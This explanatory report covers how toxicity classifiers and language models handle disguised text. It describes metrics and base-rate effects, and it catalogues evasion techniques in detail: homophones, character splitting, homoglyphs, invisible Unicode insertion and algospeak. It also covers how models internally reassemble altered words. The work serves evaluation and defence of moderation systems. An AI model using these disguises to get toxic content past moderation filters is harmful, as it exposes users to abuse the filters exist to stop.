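# Why language-model toxicity classifiers miss disguised text, and how tuning on a few examples makes them flag harmless text

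## How language models judge toxicity and how their errors are counted

A toxicity detector is a program that labels text as toxic or benign. Toxic text insults, threatens, demeans or incites hatred, and all other text is benign. Platforms and publishers use detectors to choose which posts and comments to remove and which to send to human moderators. Developers of language models use detectors to check training data and the text their models produce.

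Whoever writes the policy or labels the dataset decides what counts as toxic or hateful, and their definitions differ. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the widely used detector Perspective, defines toxic text as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of tests for hate-speech detectors, defines hate speech more narrowly, as abuse that targets people for belonging to a protected group. Flagging "You're a hopeless driver" is therefore probably correct by Jigsaw's definition but an error by HateCheck's, so an error count is valid only for the definition used to produce it.

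Some errors come from altered spelling, not from how toxicity is defined. Anyone who reads English can easily read "ch0colate", but software often fails to recognize the word. Researchers call such a change of characters a perturbation, and text that contains one is disguised text, whether it is toxic or benign.

### Three kinds of classifier

The simplest toxicity detector is a list of words. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) simulated one by taking the ten words that best predicted toxicity in 1.7 million online comments and removing every comment that contained any of them. The filter found about a third of the toxic comments, and roughly four in ten of its removals were mistakes. Because a word list only matches strings, it misses insults with unlisted spellings and removes comments that quote a listed word to object to it.

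A trained classifier replaces the list with a statistical model. Its builders collect texts that people have labelled toxic or benign, then adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it, also called parameters) so that its output matches the labels as often as possible. The output is usually a score between 0 and 1, and the operator flags texts that score above a chosen threshold. Perspective, free to use since 2017, is the best-known example and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The version that Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe in *A New Generation of Perspective API* was trained on 38 million labelled records and has at most 268 million parameters, which is small by present standards.

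A large language model needs no special training to classify toxicity. The operator writes a prompt that defines toxicity and asks for a label. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) told their models to answer 1 for text with aggression, insults, discrimination or threats, and to copy out the toxic part. The models were to answer 0 for ordinary negative remarks ("This movie is bad") and for text of unclear meaning. A model that cannot decipher a disguised sentence is therefore following the prompt when it answers 0. The operator also cannot adjust the threshold for calling text toxic without retrieving the probabilities behind the label.

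### Tokens, examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning

Most trained classifiers and nearly all large language models work on tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer first cuts each sentence into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number. "Chocolate" may be a single token. "Ch0colate" is unlikely to be in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer will probably split it into fragments, perhaps "ch", "0" and "colate". The model then receives numbers with no built-in link to the number for "chocolate", though it may or may not have learned the link from similar spellings in its training data. Lees and colleagues identified misspellings, emojis and obfuscation as weak points of fixed vocabularies, and built their version of Perspective to work on raw bytes.

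To try to improve how a language model judges disguised text, an operator can put labelled examples in the prompt, before the text to be judged. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the examples don't affect later prompts that leave them out. Yang and colleagues used ten examples for each kind of disguise, each with its label and a short explanation.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on the examples, shifting its weights so that it is more likely to give the desired labels. The shift affects every text the model handles afterwards, including the great majority that look nothing like the examples. Fine-tuning can be done with very few examples. Yang and colleagues used sets of 10, 20 and 40, and 10 was the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted.

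### Four cells and five measures

Whatever the system, its mistakes come in two kinds. Take an invented test set of 200 texts, half of them toxic, and a classifier A with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Benign | 10 (false positives, FP) | 90 (true negatives, TN) | 100 |

All the usual measures come from these four cells.

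| Measure | Formula | Classifier A |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 90 = 89% |
| F1, toxic class | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 190 = 0.84 |
| Macro-F1 | mean of F1 for the toxic and benign classes | (0.84 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.85 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the simple average of this F1 and a second F1 calculated with benign as the class to be found (here 180 / 210 = 0.86). Yang and colleagues call the false-positive rate the "error rate".

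Accuracy, the share of all texts that a classifier labels correctly, is 85% here. On real comments, this measure can be nearly useless because so few are toxic. Only 5.9% of the comments used to test the ten-word filter were toxic, so a filter that removed nothing would have been 94.1% accurate. The ten-word filter was almost 95% accurate, even though it missed two thirds of the toxic comments.

### Why a half-toxic test set misleads

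Detection rate and false-positive rate each use one row of the table of results, so neither depends on how many toxic and benign texts the test happens to contain. Precision and F1 mix the rows. If a share *p* of all posts is toxic, then

precision = (*p* × detection rate) / (*p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate).

If classifier A is used on a platform where one post in a hundred is toxic, and both of its rates stay the same, it will flag 80 of the 100 toxic posts and 990 of the 9,900 benign ones among 10,000 posts. Its precision drops from 89% to 7.5%. Neglecting this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the literature on it back to 1980.

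Now compare A with an invented classifier B, which catches 98% of toxic texts and flags 30% of benign ones.

| | F1, half toxic | Precision, half toxic | F1, 1% toxic | Precision, 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A (80% caught, 10% false flags) | 0.84 | 89% | 0.14 | 7.5% |
| Classifier B (98% caught, 30% false flags) | 0.86 | 77% | 0.06 | 3.2% |

On the balanced test, where half the texts are toxic, B has a higher F1 than A even though it flags three times as many harmless texts. On the platform, its F1 is less than half of A's. B's macro-F1 on the balanced test is only slightly lower than A's, at 0.84 against 0.85. Anyone who tunes a classifier and reports only F1 on balanced data can therefore report an improvement when the classifier has become much worse for ordinary users.

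Balanced tests are nonetheless common because toxic text is rare, and a random sample would contain too little of it to measure detection. Yang and colleagues built their test data from 2,533 toxic and 2,696 benign sentences. Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, started with a collection that had about ten benign comments for each toxic one and resampled it to have equal numbers of each.

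Hate speech is much rarer on Twitter than in research datasets. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022, across eight languages and four countries, and found that 0.7% were hateful on average. *NaijaHate* (2024) puts the figure at 0.16% for Nigerian Twitter, compared with 31% in the usual English hate-speech datasets. *HateDay* also compared the average precision of public detectors, a summary of precision across all thresholds, on three kinds of data. It was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of this drop occurs because average precision falls as hateful text becomes rarer, even when the classifier is equally good at telling the classes apart. The detectors also had difficulty separating hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, which made up about a third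 of the fifty highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Trained classifiers generally beat two prompted language models, but those had eight billion parameters each and date from 2024, so the ranking is a poor guide to current models.

A platform's error rate depends on whether mistakes are counted as a share of removals or of all content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for all enforcement, including on images. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content in an earlier quarter. The two figures are compatible because about 9% of removals can be mistakes while those mistakes are a tiny share of hundreds of billions of posts.

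Neither figure measures the detection rate, which is harder to obtain because someone has to search unflagged posts for harmful ones. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 random posts and judged 27 harmful. Bluesky's service had labelled 6 of those, a detection rate of 22%. On a separate sample of posts that the service had labelled, its precision was 84%. The detection rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 27 posts, and these include images as well as text. All six detected posts carried labels that software applies, chiefly for sexual and graphic material. The service missed all the harmful posts in the categories that moderators label by hand, which include rudeness, threats and intolerance.

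### From the first misspelling attacks to the end of Perspective

In February 2017, soon after Perspective's release, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested it in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They took nine sample phrases from its demonstration website, all with toxicity scores between 79% and 91%, and altered the insulting words with a doubled letter, a letter swap, or stray dots and spaces. Every score fell to 20% or below. They then inserted "not" into the phrases with their original spelling, which turned most of the insults into denials, but the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Nine phrases are too few to show how often either error occurs in practice, but they show that Perspective made both from the start. The paper also noted that correcting the spelling before classification might raise the number of false alarms.

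HateCheck tests classifiers systematically with 3,728 short English cases in 29 groups. Five groups cover spelling: swapped letters, missing letters, missing word boundaries, added spaces, and digits in place of letters. In December 2020, Perspective recognised 98.6% of plainly worded expressions of hatred but between 68% and 89% of the cases in the spelling groups. Röttger and colleagues also tested a version of BERT, a smaller language model, that they had fine-tuned on labelled tweets. It recognised 88.6% of the plainly worded cases and between 44% and 70% of those in the spelling groups.

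Perspective did worse on the harmless cases, classifying only 48.2% of them correctly. It was right on just 3.8% of the sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of some group deserves to die. Röttger and colleagues wrote the harmless cases to resemble hate speech, so these results don't estimate how often Perspective wrongly flags everyday text. Another limitation is that all the cases in the five spelling groups are hateful, so a classifier that flagged every odd spelling would get them all right. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages and adapted the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin script.

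Jigsaw deployed its byte-level model in December 2021 for ten additional languages. Lees and colleagues tested it on English comments in which they had replaced up to half of the letters. Every model did worse as more letters were replaced, but the byte-level model still outperformed the others. After further training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced, both toxic and benign, it ranked toxic comments above benign ones as well as it had on clean text.

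Perspective is still available in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end after December 31, and Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests after February. Early results already can't be checked, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic than an earlier version had in the same well-known set.

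General language models are taking over much of the work of moderation. In *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins still described prompting GPT-3 as a "low-effort" alternative to Perspective. In 2026, Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement against nudity. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, the advice to people losing Perspective is to use a language model instead.

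These models were trained on far more misspelled text than the 2017 version of Perspective, and they can explain their answers. Yet they still miss toxic text that people can easily read when someone has swapped, split or respelled a few characters. Fine-tuning them on disguised examples, the obvious fix, can make them flag harmless text. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on ten such examples, it caught nearly all the disguised toxic text in their tests, but it also flagged 31% of the harmless sentences, up from 3%.

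## How words are disguised while staying readable

A disguise works only if readers can recover the original word, so every perturbation preserves some feature of it. "Ch0colate" keeps the shape of "chocolate", and "choklit" keeps its sound. A writer can also shuffle the letters or replace the word with a picture, and the reader works out the rest from context. The choice of disguise depends heavily on the writing system, and researchers have compiled separate catalogues for Chinese, Korean and English.

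### Chinese

A Chinese character stands for one syllable and usually has its own meaning. Most characters are made of smaller components, and many sound the same as others. Each character can also be written in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin sounds in Latin letters. Yang and colleagues used these features to define eight kinds of perturbation, three based on shape, three on sound and two on order or meaning. They applied all eight to toxic sentences to build CNTP, a dataset of about 20,000 disguised sentences. The examples here are harmless words. The scores are the average ratings four native speakers gave CNTP's sentences, from 1 (completely unreadable) to 5 (fully readable).

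| Kind | Example | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Visually similar character | 池 ("pond") → 也 | 3.7 |
| Splitting into parts | 树 ("tree") → 木又寸 | 3.5 |
| Traditional script | 乐 ("happy") → 樂 | 4.5 |
| Pinyin initials | 生日 ("birthday") → SR | 3.5 |
| Full pinyin | 大人 ("grown-up") → da ren | 4.4 |
| Homophone | 苹果 ("apple") → 平果 | 4.2 |
| Shuffling | 计算 ("calculate") → 算计 ("scheme") | 3.8 |
| Emoji | 腿 ("leg") → 🦵 | 3.9 |

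Splitting a character keeps nearly every stroke but produces several characters, each with its own meaning. The character for "tree", for example, splits into characters meaning "wood", "again" and "inch". Traditional characters are hardly a disguise, since they are the normal script in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. Traditional characters and full pinyin are the easiest disguises for people to read, and language models also miss them least.

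Pinyin initials omit most of the word. SR can be short for "birthday", but it also fits 杀人 (*sha ren*, "to kill someone"). Full pinyin without tone marks is less ambiguous, but *da ren* could still mean "grown-up" or 打人, "to hit someone". A harmless term can therefore look like a violent one, and a reader can tell them apart only from the rest of the sentence.

Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, studied disguises based on sound in more detail. Their dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, holds 500 comments by users of RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. They sorted the comments by what the writer had put in place of the original character:

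- **Another character.** 我不李姐 literally means "I not Miss Li". Read aloud, it is 我不理解, "I don't understand".
- **Letters.** In 人见人eye, the English word "eye" stands for 爱 (*ài*, "love"), and the phrase describes a child whom everyone loves.
- **Digits.** 88 (*bā bā*) stands for "bye-bye".
- **A mixture.** 1个鸡会 has a digit for "one" and the character for "chicken" in place of the first half of 机会, "chance".

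In Mandarin, "Miss Li" is a perfect homophone of "understand" because the two have the same consonants, vowels and tones (pitch patterns that distinguish words). 88 is only a near-homophone of "bye-bye". Other near-homophones change just the tone, as between *mǎi* ("buy") and *mài* ("sell"), or swap similar consonants that speakers of some dialects pronounce alike, such as *z* and *zh* or *n* and *l*. According to Guo and colleagues, near-homophones are far more common than perfect ones in practice. They are also harder to undo, because looking up every character with the same pinyin will not find a word that began with a different consonant.

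Disguises based on shape can use characters from other scripts. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 加 ("add"), which a writer can split into its Chinese parts, 力口, or imitate with two Japanese letters, カロ. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but a program receives unrelated codes. Characters that look alike but have different codes are called homoglyphs. When annotators compared 200 matched pairs of disguised texts, they preferred the cross-script version in 148 and the split version in 20.

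### Korean

The Korean alphabet groups its letters into square blocks, one for each syllable. The block 한 (*han*) contains ㅎ (*h*), ㅏ (*a*) and ㄴ (*n*). Every block has an initial consonant and a vowel, and some also have a final consonant. There are 19 initials, 21 vowels and 28 options for the final (27 finals or none), which gives 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 possible blocks. Changing one letter of 한, or dropping its final, can produce 65 other blocks, many of which look or sound similar.

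*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 rules for altering Korean into five classes and uses them to build a dataset called KOTOX.

| Class | What makes it possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phonological | Consonants come in similar-sounding sets, such as ㄱ, ㅋ and ㄲ | 한국인 ("Korean person") → 헌쿡인 |
| Iconological | Blocks consist of simple geometric parts | 멍멍이 ("doggy") → 댕댕이 |
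| Transliteration | Readers also know Latin letters and basic Chinese characters | 공부 ("study") → Gongbu |
| Syntactic | Readers take in whole blocks and tolerate odd spacing | 외국여행 ("trip abroad") → 외여국행 |
| Pragmatic | Nothing specific to Korean | Hearts, brackets or emoticons around a word |

Several phonological rules use the differences between how Korean is spelled and how it is pronounced. In speech, a final consonant often moves to the start of the next syllable, so 할아버지 ("grandfather") sounds like 하라버지, and a writer can spell it that way. Other rules add a final consonant to a syllable block that has none. The iconological class includes rotation. For example, the Korean word for "tears" becomes two other valid blocks when turned upside down. Transliteration can also follow translation, so a Korean phrase meaning "don't go" becomes 돈트 고, the English words written in Korean letters.

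The pragmatic class adds symbols that make a sentence look friendlier or more cluttered, without changing any words. It would work equally well in English.

### English

*ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynEscape, an English dataset with nine kinds of alteration, six of which change the characters in a word.

| Kind | "Chocolate" becomes |
|---|---|
| Insertion | ch#ocolate |
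| Repetition | chocoolaate |
| Swapping | chocoalte |
| Removal | chocolte |
| Look-alike (homoglyph) | ch0colate |
| Masking | ch*c*late |

The other three replace phrases with abbreviations, add unrelated words, or open the text with a claim to expertise. The last two don't change any spelling, so they are not perturbations in the sense used here.

Inserting or repeating characters keeps all the original letters in order, while removing or masking letters leaves the reader to supply them. Swapping letters scrambles the word, but according to *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019), people can read scrambled words with some effort if the words are long enough, especially when the first and last letters stay in place.

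Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, asked crowd workers to judge respelled English. They took spellings people had used on social media, put one into each of a set of news comments, and showed the workers the result next to the original. After discarding answers from workers who could not point to the altered word, they had 1,707 sentences, and the workers had accepted 1,339 of them. The workers rejected more than 30% of the sentences with special characters or missing letters. They accepted 88.8% of those in which capitals pick out a second word, as in "breakFAST" for a hurried meal. Ye and colleagues suggest that lost characters make it harder to connect the altered word to the original.

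### What each writing system makes possible

English spelling is redundant, so readers can still recognize a word when a letter is missing or out of place. The altered spelling is nearly always absent from dictionaries, so a program can detect that something is odd even if it cannot identify the intended word.

Chinese offers far more substitutes. Mandarin has fewer than 1,500 distinct syllables, even counting tones, for several thousand common characters, so most characters have several homophones. Each substitute is a correctly written character, so a disguise such as "Miss Li" contains no misspelling for a program to find, and the disguised sentence may even make sense. Shuffling can likewise turn one real word into another, as with "calculate" and "scheme". A classifier that looks for malformed words will miss such cases. Treating every out-of-place character as suspicious will flag many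 puns and typing errors.

Korean letters spell sounds, so writers can respell a word by ear, as in English. They can also rearrange or imitate the parts of Korean's syllable blocks, as they do with Chinese characters. The altered blocks are usually valid on their own but often don't form valid words.

### Keeping disguised text readable

Test-set builders have to decide how much of each text to alter. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced 30% of the characters in each Chinese sentence with homophones, and used the same rate for emoji. They found that higher rates made sentences hard to understand, while lower rates disrupted them too little. Yang and colleagues followed this precedent in CNTP, altering an average of 28% of the characters in each sentence.

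Rates of disguise are not directly comparable across datasets, because each dataset selects and alters text differently. Xiao and colleagues replaced any keyword that appeared in their dictionary, toxic or not. For CNTP, Yang and colleagues altered only the words that GPT-4o-mini identified as toxic, and annotators judged its choices correct in 98.6% of cases. DynEscape alters 20% of the words in a text, chosen from a list of 5,600 that influence toxicity judgements. KOTOX applies two, three or four rules in succession to each sentence, and each rule targets 30% or 50% of the sentence's units. A model that does worse on one dataset than on another may therefore simply have faced heavier disguise.

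Most of the teams then checked that people could still read the altered text. CNTP's average readability is 3.94 out of 5, and Yang and colleagues discarded sentences that scored below 3. The cut-off seems to have removed very few, since eight versions of every toxic sentence would make 20,264 and the finished dataset has 20,087. Either the perturbations were mild enough for nearly all sentences to pass, or the raters were lenient. For DynEscape, three master's students compared 450 altered texts with their originals and rated their consistency of meaning at 0.88 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

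Asking people to restore the original text gives stronger evidence of readability than asking them to rate it, because someone who has seen the original may overestimate how easy the disguised version is to read. Lee and colleagues asked three native speakers to write out the originals of 500 disguised Korean sentences. The speakers recovered nearly all of the meaning but not always the exact wording, averaging 95.6 out of 100 on a measure of similarity in meaning and 82.1 on a stricter measure of overlap between strings of characters. KOTOX's human validators also had six to thirteen years of experience in online communities, so other readers might do worse.

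Wang and colleagues showed two annotators single disguised characters with no context, and the annotators named the original character correctly in 99.13% of 1,144 attempts. They made no mistakes on cross-script forms, but judging from the published percentages, only about 30 of the 572 forms were cross-script.

A sentence can become unreadable even when every character in it is easy to recover alone. Wang and colleagues show this with the idiom 小肚鸡肠 ("narrow-minded", literally "small belly, chicken guts"). Splitting its last three characters as far as possible produces a string that begins 小月土又鸟月, which they judge difficult for readers to identify. The reader has to work out where each character ends as well as what it is. We learn little about moderation when a model fails on such a string, since people fail on it too.

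### Perturbations made by rule and by people

Researchers can build large, orderly datasets by using rules to disguise text. They know the original of every disguised sentence, can apply the same change to thousands of others, and can represent each kind of disguise equally. But people may never write the disguises that the rules produce.

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, checked whether people use the disguised spellings that programs generate. They had three existing programs disguise offensive English words in every way their rules allowed, then searched for the results in 34 million news comments and on Reddit, where a spelling counted as present if at least 50 commenters had used it. TextBugger imitates typing errors, and 52% of its spellings appeared on Reddit and 7% in the news comments. The other two programs rely on accented or look-alike letters, and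 at most about 3% of their spellings appeared in either place. The Reddit figures are rough because they come from only five words.

People disguised words by putting hyphens inside them ("de-pres-sion"), stretching them ("diiirty"), capitalizing parts of them to add a second meaning, and swapping in letters that sound similar ("republikan"). Le and colleagues argue that no fixed set of rules could generate all of these spellings, since repeating a letter one more time makes a new one.

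They therefore gathered spellings from 18 million sentences written by people. Their program gives each word a code for its sound, treats digits and symbols as the letters they resemble, and groups words that share a code and differ by only a few characters. This yielded more than 600,000 perturbations. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) describes a later database of over two million spellings, sorted into more than 400,000 sounds. Ye and colleagues point out that the method also makes false matches, such as "maim" with "mam", which is one reason they needed crowd workers to check their sentences. In NoisyHate, a program placed spellings that people had invented.

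PCR-ToxiCN avoids this artificiality because RedNote users wrote its comments in full. But it has only 500 comments, of which 352 are character replacements and only 29 are mixtures. These counts don't show how common each form is on RedNote, because Guo and colleagues searched for comments that fitted their four categories, dropped those that were unclear without context, and kept equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive ones.

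Experts in Korean derived KOTOX's rules from disguised reviews on Agoda, Google Maps and Booking.com, and Lee and colleagues kept 144 real reviews as a separate test. DynEscape is further from everyday text than its rules alone would make it, because Kang, Miao and colleagues selected altered texts that had already fooled detectors such as Llama 3. Its error rates therefore reflect hard cases, and detectors should do better on a random sample of altered text.

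### Ordinary reasons for unusual spelling

Many people write this way without trying to hide anything toxic. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that informal writing on social networks is full of misspellings. Many people type Chinese by entering pinyin and choosing from a list of characters, so a typing slip can produce a homophone. Guo and colleagues attribute the inoffensive half of PCR-ToxiCN mostly to wordplay and typing errors. Yang and colleagues write that Chinese internet users favour slang, abbreviations and emoji because these are quick and expressive and show that the user belongs to a group.

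Some people disguise words to get past a filter even though most toxicity policies would allow their messages. Xiao and colleagues trace the spread of homophones and emoji in Chinese partly to censorship based on word lists. English speakers use "algospeak", altered spellings and substitute words meant to avoid automated moderation. *Stronger Together* (2025) notes that they may do so to discuss sensitive subjects, and gives the example of "seggs" for "sex".

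*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) examines how Chinese customers write negative reviews in code to avoid detection. The title puns on *bào* ("newspaper"), which sounds like *bù hǎo* ("not good") said quickly. The Korean reviews behind KOTOX appear to have a similar purpose. One of the dataset's sample phrases means roughly "so that only Koreans can make it out", and another complains of a dirty bathroom.

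A fair test of a detector therefore needs disguised text that is benign. PCR-ToxiCN, KOTOX, ToxiCloakCN and DynEscape all include some. Kang, Miao and colleagues altered their benign texts in the same way as the toxic ones, so that a detector could not do well just by flagging altered spelling. Yang and colleagues altered only the toxic sentences in CNTP, so a classifier that flagged every odd spelling would score well on it, as it would on HateCheck's spelling tests.

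## Where a disguised word is lost inside the model

To label the message "She bought me ch0colate", a language model has to read the characters, recover the word "chocolate", and judge the whole message. No model has a separate part for each step, but distinguishing the steps helps to locate errors. If the model fails to recover the word here, it will probably still label the message correctly, because a harmless message with one meaningless word in it still looks harmless. In a toxic message, the disguised word is often the insult, so the same failure makes the message look harmless.

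### Reading the characters

For each token, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers set during training, and then computes with these vectors. If the zero in "ch0colate" splits the word into three tokens, the model looks up three vectors instead of the single one for "chocolate". The vector for "0" reflects how people use the digit, which has little to do with its looking like the letter "o".

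Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with one toxic sentence in all eight of their disguises. They show the token numbers GPT-4o would receive from its tokenizer, and similarity scores from text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors, so the scores estimate how much of the meaning survives processing. But the scores are for the embedding model, and GPT-4o may recover more or less of the sentence.

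Even when a word is spelled correctly, its vector can be very different from the vectors for its pieces. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured this with cosine similarity, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.21 between "assignment" and its pieces "assign" and "ment", and 0.13 between "import" and its pieces "im" and "port". These are only two words, but they show why the model's later layers have to work out the connection. In tests of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 models, the paper also found that changes to characters hurt performance more than changes to whole tokens, and that larger models were less affected.

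Altering the input text also changes the model's output. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, altered passages from Wikipedia and compared what GPT-2, a small model from 2019, generated from the clean and altered versions. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the outputs differed by 0.54 when 5% of the characters were wrong, and by 0.21 when 5% of the words were. These rates are not directly comparable, because randomly changing 5% of characters affects about 23% of five-letter words. But even when 30% of the words were replaced, the difference was only slightly larger, at 0.57. For GPT-2, one wrong character in a word therefore seems to have been nearly as disruptive as a different word. Current models are far larger and probably do better.

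Chinese disguises may produce no fragments, because split characters and homophones often reach the model as ordinary characters. The model can recognize every character and still get the wrong word.

### Recovering the word

Language models can reassemble a split word, a process researchers call detokenization. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied it in Llama2-7B, which processes text in 32 successive layers. They took words that are normally one token and split them into two to five pieces without changing any letters, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". After each layer, they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the original word than to anything else in the vocabulary. At the best layer, this was true for more than 80% of the words.

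A repeat of the test used typing errors. Each word had two neighbouring letters swapped, one letter deleted or one inserted, which also broke the word into pieces. At the best layer, the model matched only about 40% of these words to the correct spelling. It matched 66% of them in at least one layer, compared with 93.2% of the split words. Wrong letters therefore did much more harm than fragmentation alone, even though the model had the preceding 100 tokens as context. The test may understate recovery, since a vector can carry a word's meaning without lying closest to that word.

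In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) worked out how Llama2-7B combines the pieces of a split word. They compared pairs of words such as "poor", which the model combines well from "po" and "or", and "error", which it combines badly from "err" and "or". Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first. Across 6,409 such pairs, they copied the output of the attention mechanism from the successful run into the failed one. This mechanism moves information between positions in the text. Copying its output at a single early layer moved the failed run 53% of the way to the other word.

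Other pairs of words shared their first piece. For example, the model reassembled "folder" well from "fo" and "lder", but "food" badly from "fo" and "od". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each position, closed 53%. Attention thus carries information about the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines the two into a word. Busigin and Pinter found these separate roles in all twelve models they tested.

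Where a word is split into tokens matters even when every letter is intact. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama2-7B predicts sensible continuations such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts endings such as "raft", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word. A disguise that changes the split can therefore make the model misread more than the altered character.

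A simple test on the vectors after the first few layers can help show whether the model has assembled a word well. In running text, a well-assembled word scored higher than a badly assembled one 97% of the time, though the researchers made the test easier by leaving out the middle 60% of cases. Busigin and Pinter suggest using such a signal to flag failures before the model finishes its answer. It might expose "ch0colate", but nobody has shown this, since their experiments cover only correctly spelled English words. A homophone would be harder to catch because the model may assemble the substitute word well.

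A model can also recover a related but wrong word. One of Yang and colleagues' toxic sentences compares a man to a monkey, with the character for "monkey", 猴, split into 犭 and 侯. GPT-4o-mini, with ten labelled examples in its prompt, explained the pair as a disguised 狗, "dog". Both characters contain 犭, which appears in the names of many mammals, so the model may have recovered the category but not the specific animal. It still correctly labelled the sentence toxic, so a correct label is weak evidence that a model has recovered the disguised word.

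### Maths problems that survive much heavier noise

Some models don't fail completely even when every word in a text is damaged, although one wrong letter can prevent recovery. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested models on primary-school maths problems with invisible Unicode characters inserted after every visible character, including spaces. People see the original text, while the model receives single letters separated by noise. The table gives the share of problems solved.

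| Model | Clean text | One invisible character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning mode | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models handle noise better, but the Llama model did far worse than the smaller Qwen3-30B. Robustness to noise evidently depends on how a model was built or trained, in ways that its score on clean text doesn't reflect.

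Splitting words into more tokens explains little of the loss in larger models. When Zhuo and colleagues left the text clean but made every character its own token, Qwen3-30B without reasoning mode solved 91.4% of the problems, down from 94.1%, and Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 93.6% to 88.3%. Only small models had large drops, such as Qwen3-0.6B's fall from 58.9% to 24.0%. Cutting words in two at random places lowered the larger models' scores by less than one percentage point. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that models can usually reassemble a word if its letters are intact.

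Noise does more harm when the tokenizer merges it with real letters. Zhuo and colleagues replaced the invisible characters with a visible "A". Qwen3-30B solved 3.2% of the problems with one "A" after each character, fewer than it solved with two. The tokenizer had often joined the single "A" to a neighbouring letter, hiding that letter inside an unrelated token. When each character was forced into its own token, one "A" no longer did more harm than two.

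The paper's first version, from October 2025, covered invisible characters. A February 2026 revision adds shuffled letters and typing errors, which are closer to the disguises in toxicity datasets. Shuffling did surprisingly little harm. Qwen3-235B without reasoning mode still solved 71.6% of the problems when the letters of every eligible word were in random order, which makes text almost unreadable to people. Typing errors did much more harm. When every eligible word had one letter deleted, one replaced, two swapped and one added, the same model solved 3.3%, and even DeepSeek-Reasoner solved only 16.0%.

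Zhuo and colleagues attribute the difference to lost information. Shuffling keeps all the letters, whereas typing errors remove some and add misleading ones. In separate tests of the four errors, deletion was the most harmful and insertion the least. The crowd workers' judgements in NoisyHate showed that people have similar trouble with missing letters. Most disguises that stay readable make fewer changes to a word than this test did, so the 16.0% is weak evidence about a word like "ch0colate".

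### Noise removal that never appears in the answer

A model can deal with noise by writing out a clean version of the problem before solving it, or by recovering the problem internally as the text passes through its layers. Zhuo and colleagues found signs of both in Qwen3-30B with reasoning mode off and one invisible character after each visible one. The model wrote out a cleaned version in 67.3% of its answers, and about half of those were correct. In the other 32.7%, it went straight to the solution and was right a third of the time. To get these right, it must usually have recovered the problem without writing it down.

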